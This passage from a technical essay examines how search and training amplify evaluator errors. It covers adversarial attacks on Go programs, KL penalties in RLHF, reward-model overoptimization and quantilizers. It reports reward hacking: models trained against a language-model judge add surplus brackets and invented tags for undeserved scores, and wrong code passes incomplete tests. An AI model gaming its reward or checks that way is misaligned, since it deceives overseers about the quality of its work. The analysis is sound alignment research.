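Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few for training to favor a more complex method that handles them. In many test positions, the misjudgment disappeared when he edited the board to break the ring, even when the other tactical features stayed the same. He also tested three other Go programs by hand, and in all of them both the prior and the evaluator were badly wrong about rings. He was over 70% confident in the broad explanation.

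This explanation involves both the type of network and a shortage of examples, and later work partly separates the two. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. Playing at 65,536 visits per move, the program still lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

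Self-play can't be the whole cause either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. On 24 games provided by Wang and colleagues, the attack succeeded with a probability of 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against the network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The type of network therefore made a difference, at least against an existing attack, but training on human games had not removed the weakness. Large rings are rare in human play too, so an imitation prior can share this blind spot with an evaluator trained on entirely different games. A shortage of examples seems to fit all these results best.

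### Defenses and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing a ring.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked newer KataGo networks and two programs they had built to resist attack. One was the vision transformer. They made the other in nine rounds, each time training an adversary against the current network and then training the network against that adversary.

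| Network under attack | Type of attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
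| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing, which revives one of the adversary's dead groups. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website, Pelrine reproduced this attack only against KataGo without search. He won with the larger ring against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, after two failed attempts.

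The defenses did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. That network also beat nearly all the attacks it had trained against. But it had not learned to handle rings in general, so variations that a human player would handle in the same way were new problems for it. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Each addition corrects both the prior and the evaluator, but only near the added examples, and the prior's probabilities don't indicate where the remaining errors are.

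### Refutations with a low prior

An evaluator that would recognize a refutation on the board does not help if the search never reaches that position. PUCT also uses the program's own prior to pick the opponent's replies, so it reaches a low-prior refutation late, as the worked example of a misjudged move showed. The cyclic adversary avoided this problem because its search took KataGo's moves from KataGo's network. KataGo's search had to predict the adversary's moves with a prior trained on KataGo's games, and the adversary plays very differently from KataGo.

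In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues give an example where the program gives its own best move a low prior. Black can win a large group of white stones with one move, and KataGo finds it. After Lan and colleagues add two irrelevant stones elsewhere, KataGo saves four black stones instead. The winning move's prior has become so small that 50 simulations do not reveal the move's value.

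Lan and colleagues looked for such failures in 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. By adding a single stone, they could induce a losing move in 84% of the games when KataGo did not search, 100% when it ran five simulations, 79% with 25 and 21% with 50. A very small search was therefore less reliable than no search, though 19 games are few. Wang and colleagues object that the setup is unrealistic, because KataGo's network also takes the recent moves as input, and the altered record implies that KataGo had just chosen a pointless one. Lan and colleagues also found that the network relied too much on the last move. When they averaged the prior over two orderings of the recent moves, the no-search rate fell from 84% to 58%.

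Blind spots also occur without any tampering. Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, is often considered the hardest Go problem ever composed. Wu wrote on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street that earlier programs almost completely failed at it, missing many of the key moves because of its unusual shapes. He trained KataGo for another week, starting about 70% of the games from positions in the problem. KataGo rediscovered one of the strangest key moves only in the last few days. Even then, the search needed tens of thousands of simulations in some lines to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

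*Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, examined 60 million positions in a chess puzzle without finding the forced checkmate. Its prior gave the correct first move a probability of 7.4%, and that move received the same share of the search, a density ratio of 1. That share was more than four million positions, so the difficulty lay later in the winning line, which includes a sacrifice by a player already behind in material. The sacrifice looks bad to the evaluator until the search has seen the whole checkmate.

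In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) describe a similar failure in a chess game between Leela and Stockfish. Leela missed a forced mate in five moves even after examining over a million positions. Alpha-beta search, the traditional method in chess programs, does not rely on a learned prior to decide which lines to examine, and Zhou and Riis say it would typically find such a mate almost at once.

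### When prior and evaluator contradict each other

A prior and evaluator can disagree even when they share a network. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen and colleagues (2023) found many positions in which AlphaZero's prior and evaluator contradicted each other, and showed that the evaluator could generalize poorly while the prior played an optimal strategy. Their modified training method reduced the contradictions by up to 76% and the average value error by up to 55%.

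When the prior and evaluator disagree, one of them may still be right, and search can use it to correct the other. Zhou and Riis built a chess position in which Leela's prior gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50%, while its evaluator put the chance of winning after the correct move at 90%. The search switched to the correct move after examining a few positions.

Search corrects a mistake more slowly when the prior and the evaluator both favor it. Haque's *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) gives an example from a chess endgame in which one king move wins and another only draws. Leela's prior gave the drawing move 32% and the winning move 28%, and its evaluator also scored the drawing move higher, 0.91 to 0.85. The search needed about 12,000 simulations to choose the winning move.

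When the prior and the evaluator have learned from the same data, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In the cyclic attack they agree, so a check for contradictions between them would probably find nothing wrong until late in the game.

### Endgames with known answers

Haque's study also measures how often deeper search helps. Endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play for every chess position with few pieces, so they allow an exact count of a program's mistakes. Haque tested Leela on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces and counted every move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

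| Simulations per move | Mistakes by the strong network |
|---|---|
| None | 47,586 |
| 400 | 714 |
| 800 | 249 |
| 1,600 | 89 |

Search removed more than 99% of the mistakes, but it also introduced a few. In one position, the prior correctly favored a winning pawn move. The evaluator rated a drawing king move slightly higher, and every search up to 1,600 simulations chose it. Haque concludes that search does worse than the prior alone when large value errors persist throughout the positions that follow a move.

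Results from Go endgames are less favorable. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo with a program that solves certain endgames exactly. On 22 published problems, the prior alone found a correct move 58% of the time, and a search of 100 visits raised this to 74%. They then doubled the search repeatedly, up to 102,400 visits. The success rate rose steadily with a weak network, but with a strong one it rose at first and then began to fall.

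In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later abandoned it for a losing one. In another, a losing move started with a low prior but received nearly all of the 25,600 visits. The same happened with the misjudged move in the earlier worked example. This evidence comes from a small set of unusual problems, and Husna and Müller suspect that some of the choices were due to chance. But it shows that exact rules and a large search are not always enough to choose a winning move.

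More typically, deeper search reduces errors without eliminating them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared Leela's evaluations of positions before and after its recommended move, which should agree if the move is best. With eight times as much search, the number of inconsistencies fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

### An opponent that looks for the error

One objection is that an opponent steers the game toward the error in the attacks on KataGo, whereas the argument for a prior concerns errors that a system's own search finds. The objection is right about how often such errors would arise. Wu says that a notable case of a large ring occurs in high-level professional play only once every few years, so a trained adversary's 97% win rate doesn't show how often KataGo would reach such positions without an adversary.

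The attacks are still evidence about the first premise. The adversary can only place its own stones or pass, so KataGo's prior and search choose all of its losing moves. Under the premise, errors should be small on moves the prior favors, but here they decide the game. In the endgame studies, no adversary chose positions to suit its attack, and search sometimes switched from a good move to an overrated one.

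The adversary is also relevant to this problem because its training was a search against a frozen network, and nothing kept that search close to KataGo's prior. Training a language model against a frozen reward model is a similar process, and the language model can find errors in the reward model that ordinary use would almost never reach.

### Search that corrects and search that only selects

In Go and chess, unlike in many other settings, the program knows the rules exactly, so a simulated line can end in a real result, such as checkmate, which corrects the values of the moves that led to it. A line that captures the ring is nearly as useful, because the evaluator evaluates the board correctly once the stones are gone. Deeper search therefore adds information that the evaluator did not have. Even the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 72% as KataGo's search grew from 4,096 visits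 to ten million.

With exact rules, a strong prior can preserve an error. Suppose that an opponent has one winning reply with a prior probability of 0.001, and that all the other replies lose. The search has already established this, so the opponent's value is 1 for the winning reply and 0 for the rest. Now suppose the planner models the opponent with a fixed KL penalty of weight 0.2. The probability of the winning reply is then

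0.001 · e⁵ / (0.999 + 0.001 · e⁵) ≈ 0.13.

The planner would give a lost position an 87% chance of winning even though the refutation is visible. PUCT avoids this because its penalty weight shrinks as visits accumulate. The shrinking penalty exposes the search to overrated moves, but it also lets the search act on a refutation.

Search can correct the evaluator's error only if it reaches a real result, or at least positions that the evaluator judges well. Otherwise, a deeper search averages more estimates from the same network, which may be why KataGo's moves became worse in some endgames. In the cyclic attack, the stones around the ring often have enough liberties that KataGo would have to search further ahead to detect the danger in time to respond.

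When a system has only a learned score, its search cannot reach an actual result. A fixed reward model gives an overrated answer the same score however many other answers the system samples. A learned model of the environment has the same limitation, since a longer plan relies on more of its predictions. Extra search may still find better actions, but it cannot reveal which high scores are mistakes. This fits the MuZero experiments in Breakout, where search with the learned model never beat the prior alone. In such a system, weakening the prior as search grows gives the evaluator's errors more influence without correcting them.

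## The KL penalty in language-model training

In tree search, the prior's influence fades as simulations accumulate. In RLHF, the developer sets the prior's weight in advance and keeps it constant throughout training. This suits a reward model because further sampling does not correct its mistakes. But an output's probability under the optimal policy scales with the exponential of its score, so a weight that limits the effect of ordinary errors can fail badly on a large one.

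### The objective and its solution

For a given prompt, let a be a whole answer, q(a) its probability under the prior, and s(a) the reward model's score. Training looks for the distribution p that maximizes

Σ p(a) s(a) − β KL(p‖q).

This is the average score minus a charge for leaving the prior, and β sets the price in points of score per nat. The KL divergence here is the ordinary one, whereas PUCT implicitly uses the reversed form. The solution is

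p*(a) = q(a) exp(s(a)/β) / Z,

where Z = Σ q(a) exp(s(a)/β) makes the probabilities sum to one.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of it. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives s(a) = β ln(p*(a)/q(a)) + β ln Z. Putting this in place of the score turns the objective into

β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*).

The first part does not depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so p* is the only maximum. Its density ratio is w(a) = exp(s(a)/β)/Z, so every β points of extra score make an answer e (about 2.7) times more probable relative to the others.

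*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule. The original model supplies the prior probabilities, exp(s(a)/β) acts as the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. The weight β determines how much to trust the evidence. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains, the update treats the score almost as absolute truth when the penalty is weak, and a strong penalty makes the update modest.

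Korbak and colleagues defend the penalty mainly on the grounds that, without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect. They call this distribution collapse, and they list translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation among the tasks where researchers saw it reduce fluency and variety. The penalty therefore does more than limit exploitation, and evidence that it keeps a model fluent does not show that it stops the model from exploiting evaluator errors. The Bayesian reading takes the reward as given, though Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models are only proxies, with flaws that training can exploit.

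### Computing the penalty token by token

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm of the answer's density ratio is therefore the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' ratios. Suppose training raises one token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 and another's from 0.2 to 0.4, and leaves a third at 0.9. The logarithms of the three ratios are 0.18, 0.69 and 0, which add up to about 0.88, and the answer is now 2.4 times as probable. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.088 points. Averaging these sums over the model's own answers gives an estimate of the KL divergence.

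The usual RLHF recipe, which trains with an algorithm called PPO, includes the KL penalty in the reward at every token, as the Chinese company DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model is therefore penalized at each token where it departs from the prior, whereas the reward model scores only the whole answer. GRPO, the algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rates each one against the others. It puts the KL term directly into the training loss, which keeps the penalty out of that comparison.

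The log ratio of a single token, ln(p/q), is negative when training has made the token less likely, although the KL divergence is never negative. Here p is the token's probability under the current model and q is its probability before training. DeepSeekMath therefore used a different estimate, q/p + ln(p/q) − 1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that this estimate has the same average and is never negative. For a token whose probability has halved, the log ratio is −0.69 and the new estimate is 0.31. Both estimates are correct on average only if the samples come from the current model, and in practice they often come from a slightly older copy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects for this mismatch, which removes a systematic error from the gradient.

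### A misjudged action under the penalty

In the running example, the misjudged action scores 10, against at most 1 for the ordinary actions, but is truly worth −100. Applying the formula gives these results:

| | Probability of the misjudged action | Its density ratio | KL (nats) | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.01% | 1 | 0 | 0.49 |
| β = 3 | 0.24% | 24 | 0.010 | 0.29 |
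| β = 2 | 1.1% | 113 | 0.053 | −0.60 |
| β = 1 | 56% | 5,600 | 4.5 | −56 |

Every penalty weight, including these three, does worse than the prior alone. As the penalty weakens, expected true value changes at a rate (per unit of 1/β) equal to the covariance between score and true value under the current policy. Under the prior, the ordinary actions contribute about +0.083 to this covariance and the misjudged action contributes about −0.095, so the total is negative before training starts, and it stays negative. The search in the first section that capped the density ratio at 2 reached 0.73 with the same evaluator.

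This happens because an action's weight grows exponentially with its score. At β = 2, raising the misjudged score from 10 to 20 raises that action's probability from 1.1% to 63%. The prior probability counts only through its logarithm, so making the action 1,000 times rarer under the prior offsets just 6.9β points of extra score. A larger β would keep the misjudged action's probability low, but it would also shrink the useful differences between ordinary actions. At β = 3, the exponential favors the best ordinary action over the worst by a factor of only 1.4.

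*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees a small probability of exploitation if the KL divergence is small and the prior rarely exploits the evaluator. At β = 3, both conditions hold and the probability is small. But the harm from exploitation is a hundred times larger than anything the ordinary actions can gain, so even a small probability is too high.

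Clipping every score at 1 would cut the misjudged action's probability to 0.016% at β = 1 and raise expected true value to 0.57. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares training with repeated sampling in image models, states that for scores of 0 or 1, no output at the optimum is more than e^(1/β) times as probable as under the prior. Most reward models have no ceiling on their scores, which is a worse problem when their errors are heavy-tailed.

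### Gao and colleagues' curves

The experiments of Gao and colleagues in 2022, with a large reward model standing in for human judgement, showed how this plays out in real training. They measured distance from the prior as d = √KL and found that two simple curves fit the true score. For best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, it was

d (A − B d),

and for reinforcement learning

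d (A − B ln d).

A and B are constants that they fitted for each method and reward model. Roughly, A describes how fast quality improves at first and B how fast exploitation eats into the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = A/(2B) and is back at the prior's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve is more forgiving past its peak and returns to the prior's level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. (They warn that it probably fails very close to the prior, where its slope is infinite.)

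"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases the form of its best-of-n curve on data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats from the prior. The curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. In reinforcement learning, the same A could be used for every size of reward model, so the evaluators' curves differed only in B. The true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although the larger model had been expected to exploit the evaluator sooner.

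A KL budget in nats does not carry over from one optimization method to another. In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize. Part of a model's drift can be irrelevant to the score, and the paper notes that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot while adding little KL divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when true score was plotted against the evaluator's score instead of against KL divergence.

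The same study also varied the KL penalty. At a given distance from the prior, runs with a penalty had higher evaluator scores than runs without one, but their true scores were no better. The penalty only made training settle earlier, so it worked much like stopping early. This is less surprising given that the tilted distribution in the formula has the highest average evaluator score of all distributions at a given KL divergence. A penalty should therefore raise the evaluator score more per nat, but the objective doesn't require the true score to rise with it.

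Gao and colleagues then set the KL penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They cautioned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how fast the policy moves away from a recent copy of itself, so their runs without the penalty were still constrained.

If the penalty mainly decides when to stop, the developer needs to know how far the model can move from its starting point before further optimization does harm. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons allowed better results, but they had no simple law for the effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the achievable gain from M comparisons and a budget of K nats grows roughly as the square root of ln M or K, whichever is smaller. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons,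 so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of this law with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true values. The best gain followed √(ln M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest evaluator (1 would be a perfect fit). ln M fit nearly as well, at 0.990, so the results for that evaluator hardly distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to M or √M fit far worse. The law held for best-of-n and for the tilted distribution, which they approximated by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. They did not train a policy against the evaluator, and their theory assumes independent, normally distributed true values. The theory describes how much can be learned about good answers from the data, but it does not predict what happens when training reaches a region the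 evaluator badly overrates.

### Looking for where the evaluator is reliable

The KL penalty treats distance from the prior as a sign that the evaluator may be wrong. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead use sharp peaks in the score as the sign, where a slight change to the answer loses most of the reward. They argue that exploits often sit on such peaks, while good answers lie on broader rises.

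Gradient regularization penalizes the squared length of the gradient of expected score with respect to the model's parameters. At each step, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. It uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the parameters toward values where the gradient is smaller. The penalty does not depend on the prior, so it does not limit how far the model can move from the prior while the gradient stays small.

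They tested this on general instructions, using preferences from the language model GPT-4.1 Nano, and tuned each method's strength separately. Each figure is the share of comparisons with reference answers that the trained model won.

| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
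| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty clearly beat no penalty at every size, even though the developers stopped each run early based on its win rate during training. This seems to conflict with the 2022 finding that a penalty is no better than stopping early. The two experiments used different models, algorithms and judges, so it is unclear which difference explains the discrepancy.

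Gradient regularization has weaker theoretical support than empirical support. The theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption clearly holds for language. The theory also fails when the reward model is wrong over a broad region. For example, if a reward model favors ever longer answers, its score may rise gently over a wide range of bad ones. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor a flat but wrong maximum, though they did not observe this.

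Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the prior with the current policy. In theory, this has the same effect as lowering the penalty's weight. The first round ends at q(a) exp(s(a)/β), up to normalization. The second starts from there and multiplies by exp(s(a)/β) again, so after k rounds the result is q(a) exp(k s(a)/β), which is the optimum of a single run with weight β/k. In the running example with β = 3, the misjudged action's probability would rise from 0.24% after one round to 5.2% after two and 56% after three.

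Ackermann and colleagues tested resets by training models to summarize Reddit posts, again with a large reward model as the ground truth. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 68.5% to 76.4% for one with 2.8 billion. One of the four models they tried gained nothing. Starting with a weaker penalty did not match the resets, and neither did lowering β to β/k on the same schedule, although in theory all three methods end at the same optimum.

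Their explanation is that training never reaches that optimum, so the result depends on the path training takes. After each reset, the gradient spiked and the score rose quickly. Once the score leveled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. The next round then started where the reward model was fairly reliable. This explanation is plausible and the measurements support it, but on the general instructions in the table, resets did worse than the plain penalty at two of the three sizes. Resets also give up the fixed anchor, so the evaluator's consistent errors can accumulate in the prior, as they can in AlphaZero.

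A third approach applies the penalty to only some outputs. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained image generators, whose reward models are easy to exploit. They observe that an output needs the penalty only if its score is spurious. For each image, they compare its rank in the batch under the training reward with its average rank under two other reward models. A much higher rank under the training reward suggests a spurious score, so they apply the KL penalty only to the images with the largest gaps, about 10% of each batch. GARDO also resets the reference model and gives extra reward to good images that differ from the rest.

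In one task, the reward measured how well an image matched the objects, counts and positions in the prompt. HPSv3, a model of human preference that was not used in training, provides a separate measure of image quality.

| | Trained reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Plain KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

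Without a penalty, the model exploited its reward, and images became noisy and blurred. The plain penalty prevented this but slowed learning. GARDO matched the unpenalized run on the trained reward and kept most of the image quality, but its HPSv3 score was below the original model's and well below the plain penalty's. A developer who cared mainly about avoiding damage would still choose the plain penalty here. GARDO's gate also needs other evaluators that do not share the main evaluator's mistakes, and the Go programs showed that two learned models can easily share mistakes.

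### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them largely on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. In 2025, several published recipes for this training left out the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is the most explicit about why. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving far from the original, but a model has to move far to learn long reasoning, so the penalty is unnecessary. The recipe also avoids reward models because the model being trained exploits them. Instead, an answer earns 1 if it matches the known solution and −1 otherwise. The developers rewrote their problems so that every solution is an integer, which makes matching reliable.

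DAPO scored 50 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 47 for DeepSeek's earlier model of the same size and 30 for plain GRPO. Its step-by-step comparison attributes the gain to other changes and omits the removal of the KL penalty, so the paper argues for dropping the penalty without measuring the effect. DAPO still limits each update by giving no further reward for raising a token's probability more than 28% above its value in the model copy that produced the samples. This limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can move from its starting point, since 38 rounds of such increases would allow a token's probability to reach 10,000 times its original value.

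*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training models to produce very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also removed it, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 kept it to keep training stable. DeepSeek kept the penalty as an adjustable setting. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains need different strengths, and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics.

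When reasoning recipes use a KL penalty, its weight is small. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04, from DeepSeekMath, as a common value. With a reward of 0 or 1, the bound e^(1/β) is then e²⁵, or about 70 billion. A model that solved a problem once in a million attempts before training would, at the optimum, solve it more than 99.99% of the time. So a penalty of this size hardly limits where training can end up, and mostly affects how fast and how smoothly it gets there.

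In small-scale experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when reward was rare, and its error rose during training. The KL term in these experiments measured distance from the copy of the model that had generated the latest samples, so it stabilized training but did not tie the model to human behavior or a fixed prior. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the concern that with the penalty weight β at zero, training may erase abilities that the reward doesn't test, because nothing in the objective refers to the original model. Any mixture of correct answers satisfies a correctness check equally well, but even a tiny KL penalty favors the mixture closest to the prior.

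### Exact checkers and flawed ones

If the score equals the true value, search has no errors to amplify, so the first two premises give no reason for the penalty. The covariance between score and true value is then the variance of the score, which is never negative, so weakening the penalty cannot lower the expected true value. This conclusion holds only if the score covers everything the developer cares about and other means keep training stable.

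Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with grade-school mathematics problems show both sides of the KL penalty. In one version, a program compared the answer with the known solution. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was given the known solution and judged whether the answer was correct. The figures are true accuracy after training.

| | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
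|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the program gave the reward, the KL penalty lowered the small model's score by eight points and the larger model's by almost nothing. When the judge gave the reward, training without a penalty left the larger model far worse than it had started, and the KL penalty prevented most of this decline. In these runs, models got undeserved high scores from the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL weight came from earlier experiments and was not retuned, so a better weight might have narrowed the gap between the KL penalty and gradient regularization. The program's reward was not entirely exact either, because it included points for format,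 and the unregularized small model optimized for those points at the expense of correct answers.

Test suites for code fall between the two, since a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Suppose that on some task the prior writes a correct program 10% of the time and, another 1% of the time, a wrong program that passes the tests. Both receive a score of 1, so the optimal policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio stays at ten to one for any β. At β = 1, about 23% of the programs are correct and 2.3% are exploits. At β = 0.04, the figures are about 91% and 9%.

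Whether the penalty helps here depends on how bad an exploit is. If a wrong program that passes the tests is no worse than one that fails, the weaker penalty is better, despite the flawed tests. If it does more than ten times as much harm as a correct program does good, perhaps because it deletes data or hides a security hole, each step away from the prior lowers expected value, and the penalty helps. In general, the penalty helps when the ratio of an exploit's harm to a correct answer's benefit exceeds the prior's ratio of correct answers to exploits. On hard tasks the prior's ratio can be far below one, because exploits are easier to produce than solutions.

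This calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum separately for every task. Real training adjusts one set of parameters shared by all tasks, so a trick that works on every task can spread faster than solutions that each work on only one. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that, in training with checkable rewards, more universal exploits led to more exploitation, and that this effect vanished when each prompt had its own copy of the model. It also found that sharing parameters can suppress exploits, so training with a flawed check does not always raise exploitation above the prior's rate.

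It also matters whether the checker tends to accept bad answers or reject good ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately damaged checkers and scored every output with an exact one. Training against one over-generous checker gave a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every repeated run, and a second over-generous checker led to worse exploitation. A checker that wrongly rejects good answers wastes training but does not reward bad ones.

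Many rewards that developers call verifiable come from learned models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models graded medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. Before training, the weaker grader agreed with a panel of stronger ones 76 to 82% of the time. During training, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then leveled off. The case for dropping the KL penalty does not apply to such a grader, which has the same weaknesses as a reward model even if the task looks like mathematics. A small penalty is also unlikely to be enough. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that a KL weight of 0.005 slowed the collapse only moderately when the only reward was the model's own certainty about its code.

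## Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

Under a KL penalty, one extremely high score can outweigh a tiny prior probability. Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling avoid this by using only the order of the scores. Both also cap the density ratio at a value the designer sets directly.

### Sampling from the top of the prior

A quantilizer ranks the prior's actions by score and samples from the top fraction f, measured in prior probability, in proportion to the prior. (The usual symbol is q, hence "q-quantilizer", but q(a) already denotes the prior.) Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/f times as probable as it was under the prior, so the relative probabilities of these actions stay the same. Actions below the fraction get zero probability, and an action that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability.

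With f = 1, the quantilizer is the prior, and as f shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions the prior allows. The search in the running example that doubled the probability of the better-scored half of the actions was a 0.5-quantilizer.

In that example, a 0.1-quantilizer takes the misjudged action 1 time in 1,000, which lowers its expected true value by 0.1. The ordinary actions it takes are worth about 0.95, so its expected true value is about 0.85, compared with 0.49 for the prior and −100 for maximization. A 0.01-quantilizer takes the misjudged action 1 time in 100, which reduces its expected true value to about −0.015. Expected true value is highest, at 0.86, when the fraction is about 0.14. Any fraction below about 0.02 does worse than sampling from the prior without searching.

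These results would be the same if the misjudged action scored 2 or a million instead of 10, because it would still rank first. A quantilizer's results depend only on the misjudged action's probability under the prior, how much harm the action does, and whether it ranks in the top fraction.

### The bound, and why nothing beats it when the cost is unknown

Treat the evaluator's error on action a as a hidden cost c(a), and suppose that it is never negative. A quantilizer's probabilities satisfy p(a) ≤ q(a)/f for every action. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up gives

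Σ p(a) c(a) ≤ (1/f) Σ q(a) c(a).

So a 0.1-quantilizer's average cost is at most ten times the prior's, whatever the cost function is. The running example reaches this limit. Its average cost rises from 0.011 to 0.11 because all of the cost comes from an action whose probability increases tenfold.

According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilization is optimal among strategies with a cost limit of this kind. Suppose the designer knows only that the prior's average cost is at most k. A single action a could then have a cost of k/q(a) while every other action has none. The prior's average cost would still be k, but a search that gives this action a density ratio of w(a) would have an average cost of w(a) · k. Any search's worst-case average cost is therefore k times its largest density ratio, and it is unlimited if the search ever takes an action the prior rules out.

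To guarantee harm of at most k/f, a search must keep every density ratio at or below 1/f. Within that limit, it gets the highest average score by giving each action as much probability as allowed, starting with the best-scored, which makes it a quantilizer. This optimality assumes the designer knows nothing about where the errors are. A designer who knows something about them can usually do better.

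The guarantee depends on the assumption that the cost is never negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyzes the case where the evaluator can also underrate actions. If it underrates them by at most c, the guaranteed value drops by a further c(1 − f)/f, which for a 0.1-quantilizer is nine points for every point of possible underrating. The prior's average error may be small only because underrated actions offset overrated ones, and a quantilizer may keep the overrated ones and discard the rest. According to MIRI, Taylor found a related weakness: quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

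If the evaluator can underrate actions without limit but can overrate them only by a bounded amount, Carey proves that either pure imitation or pure maximization gives a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between. If both errors are unbounded, only pure imitation has a guarantee. The same theorems are an argument against planners that add an imitation bonus to the score and take the single best action. When actions form a continuum, such a planner puts all its probability on an action with a prior probability of zero, and its worst case is unbounded.

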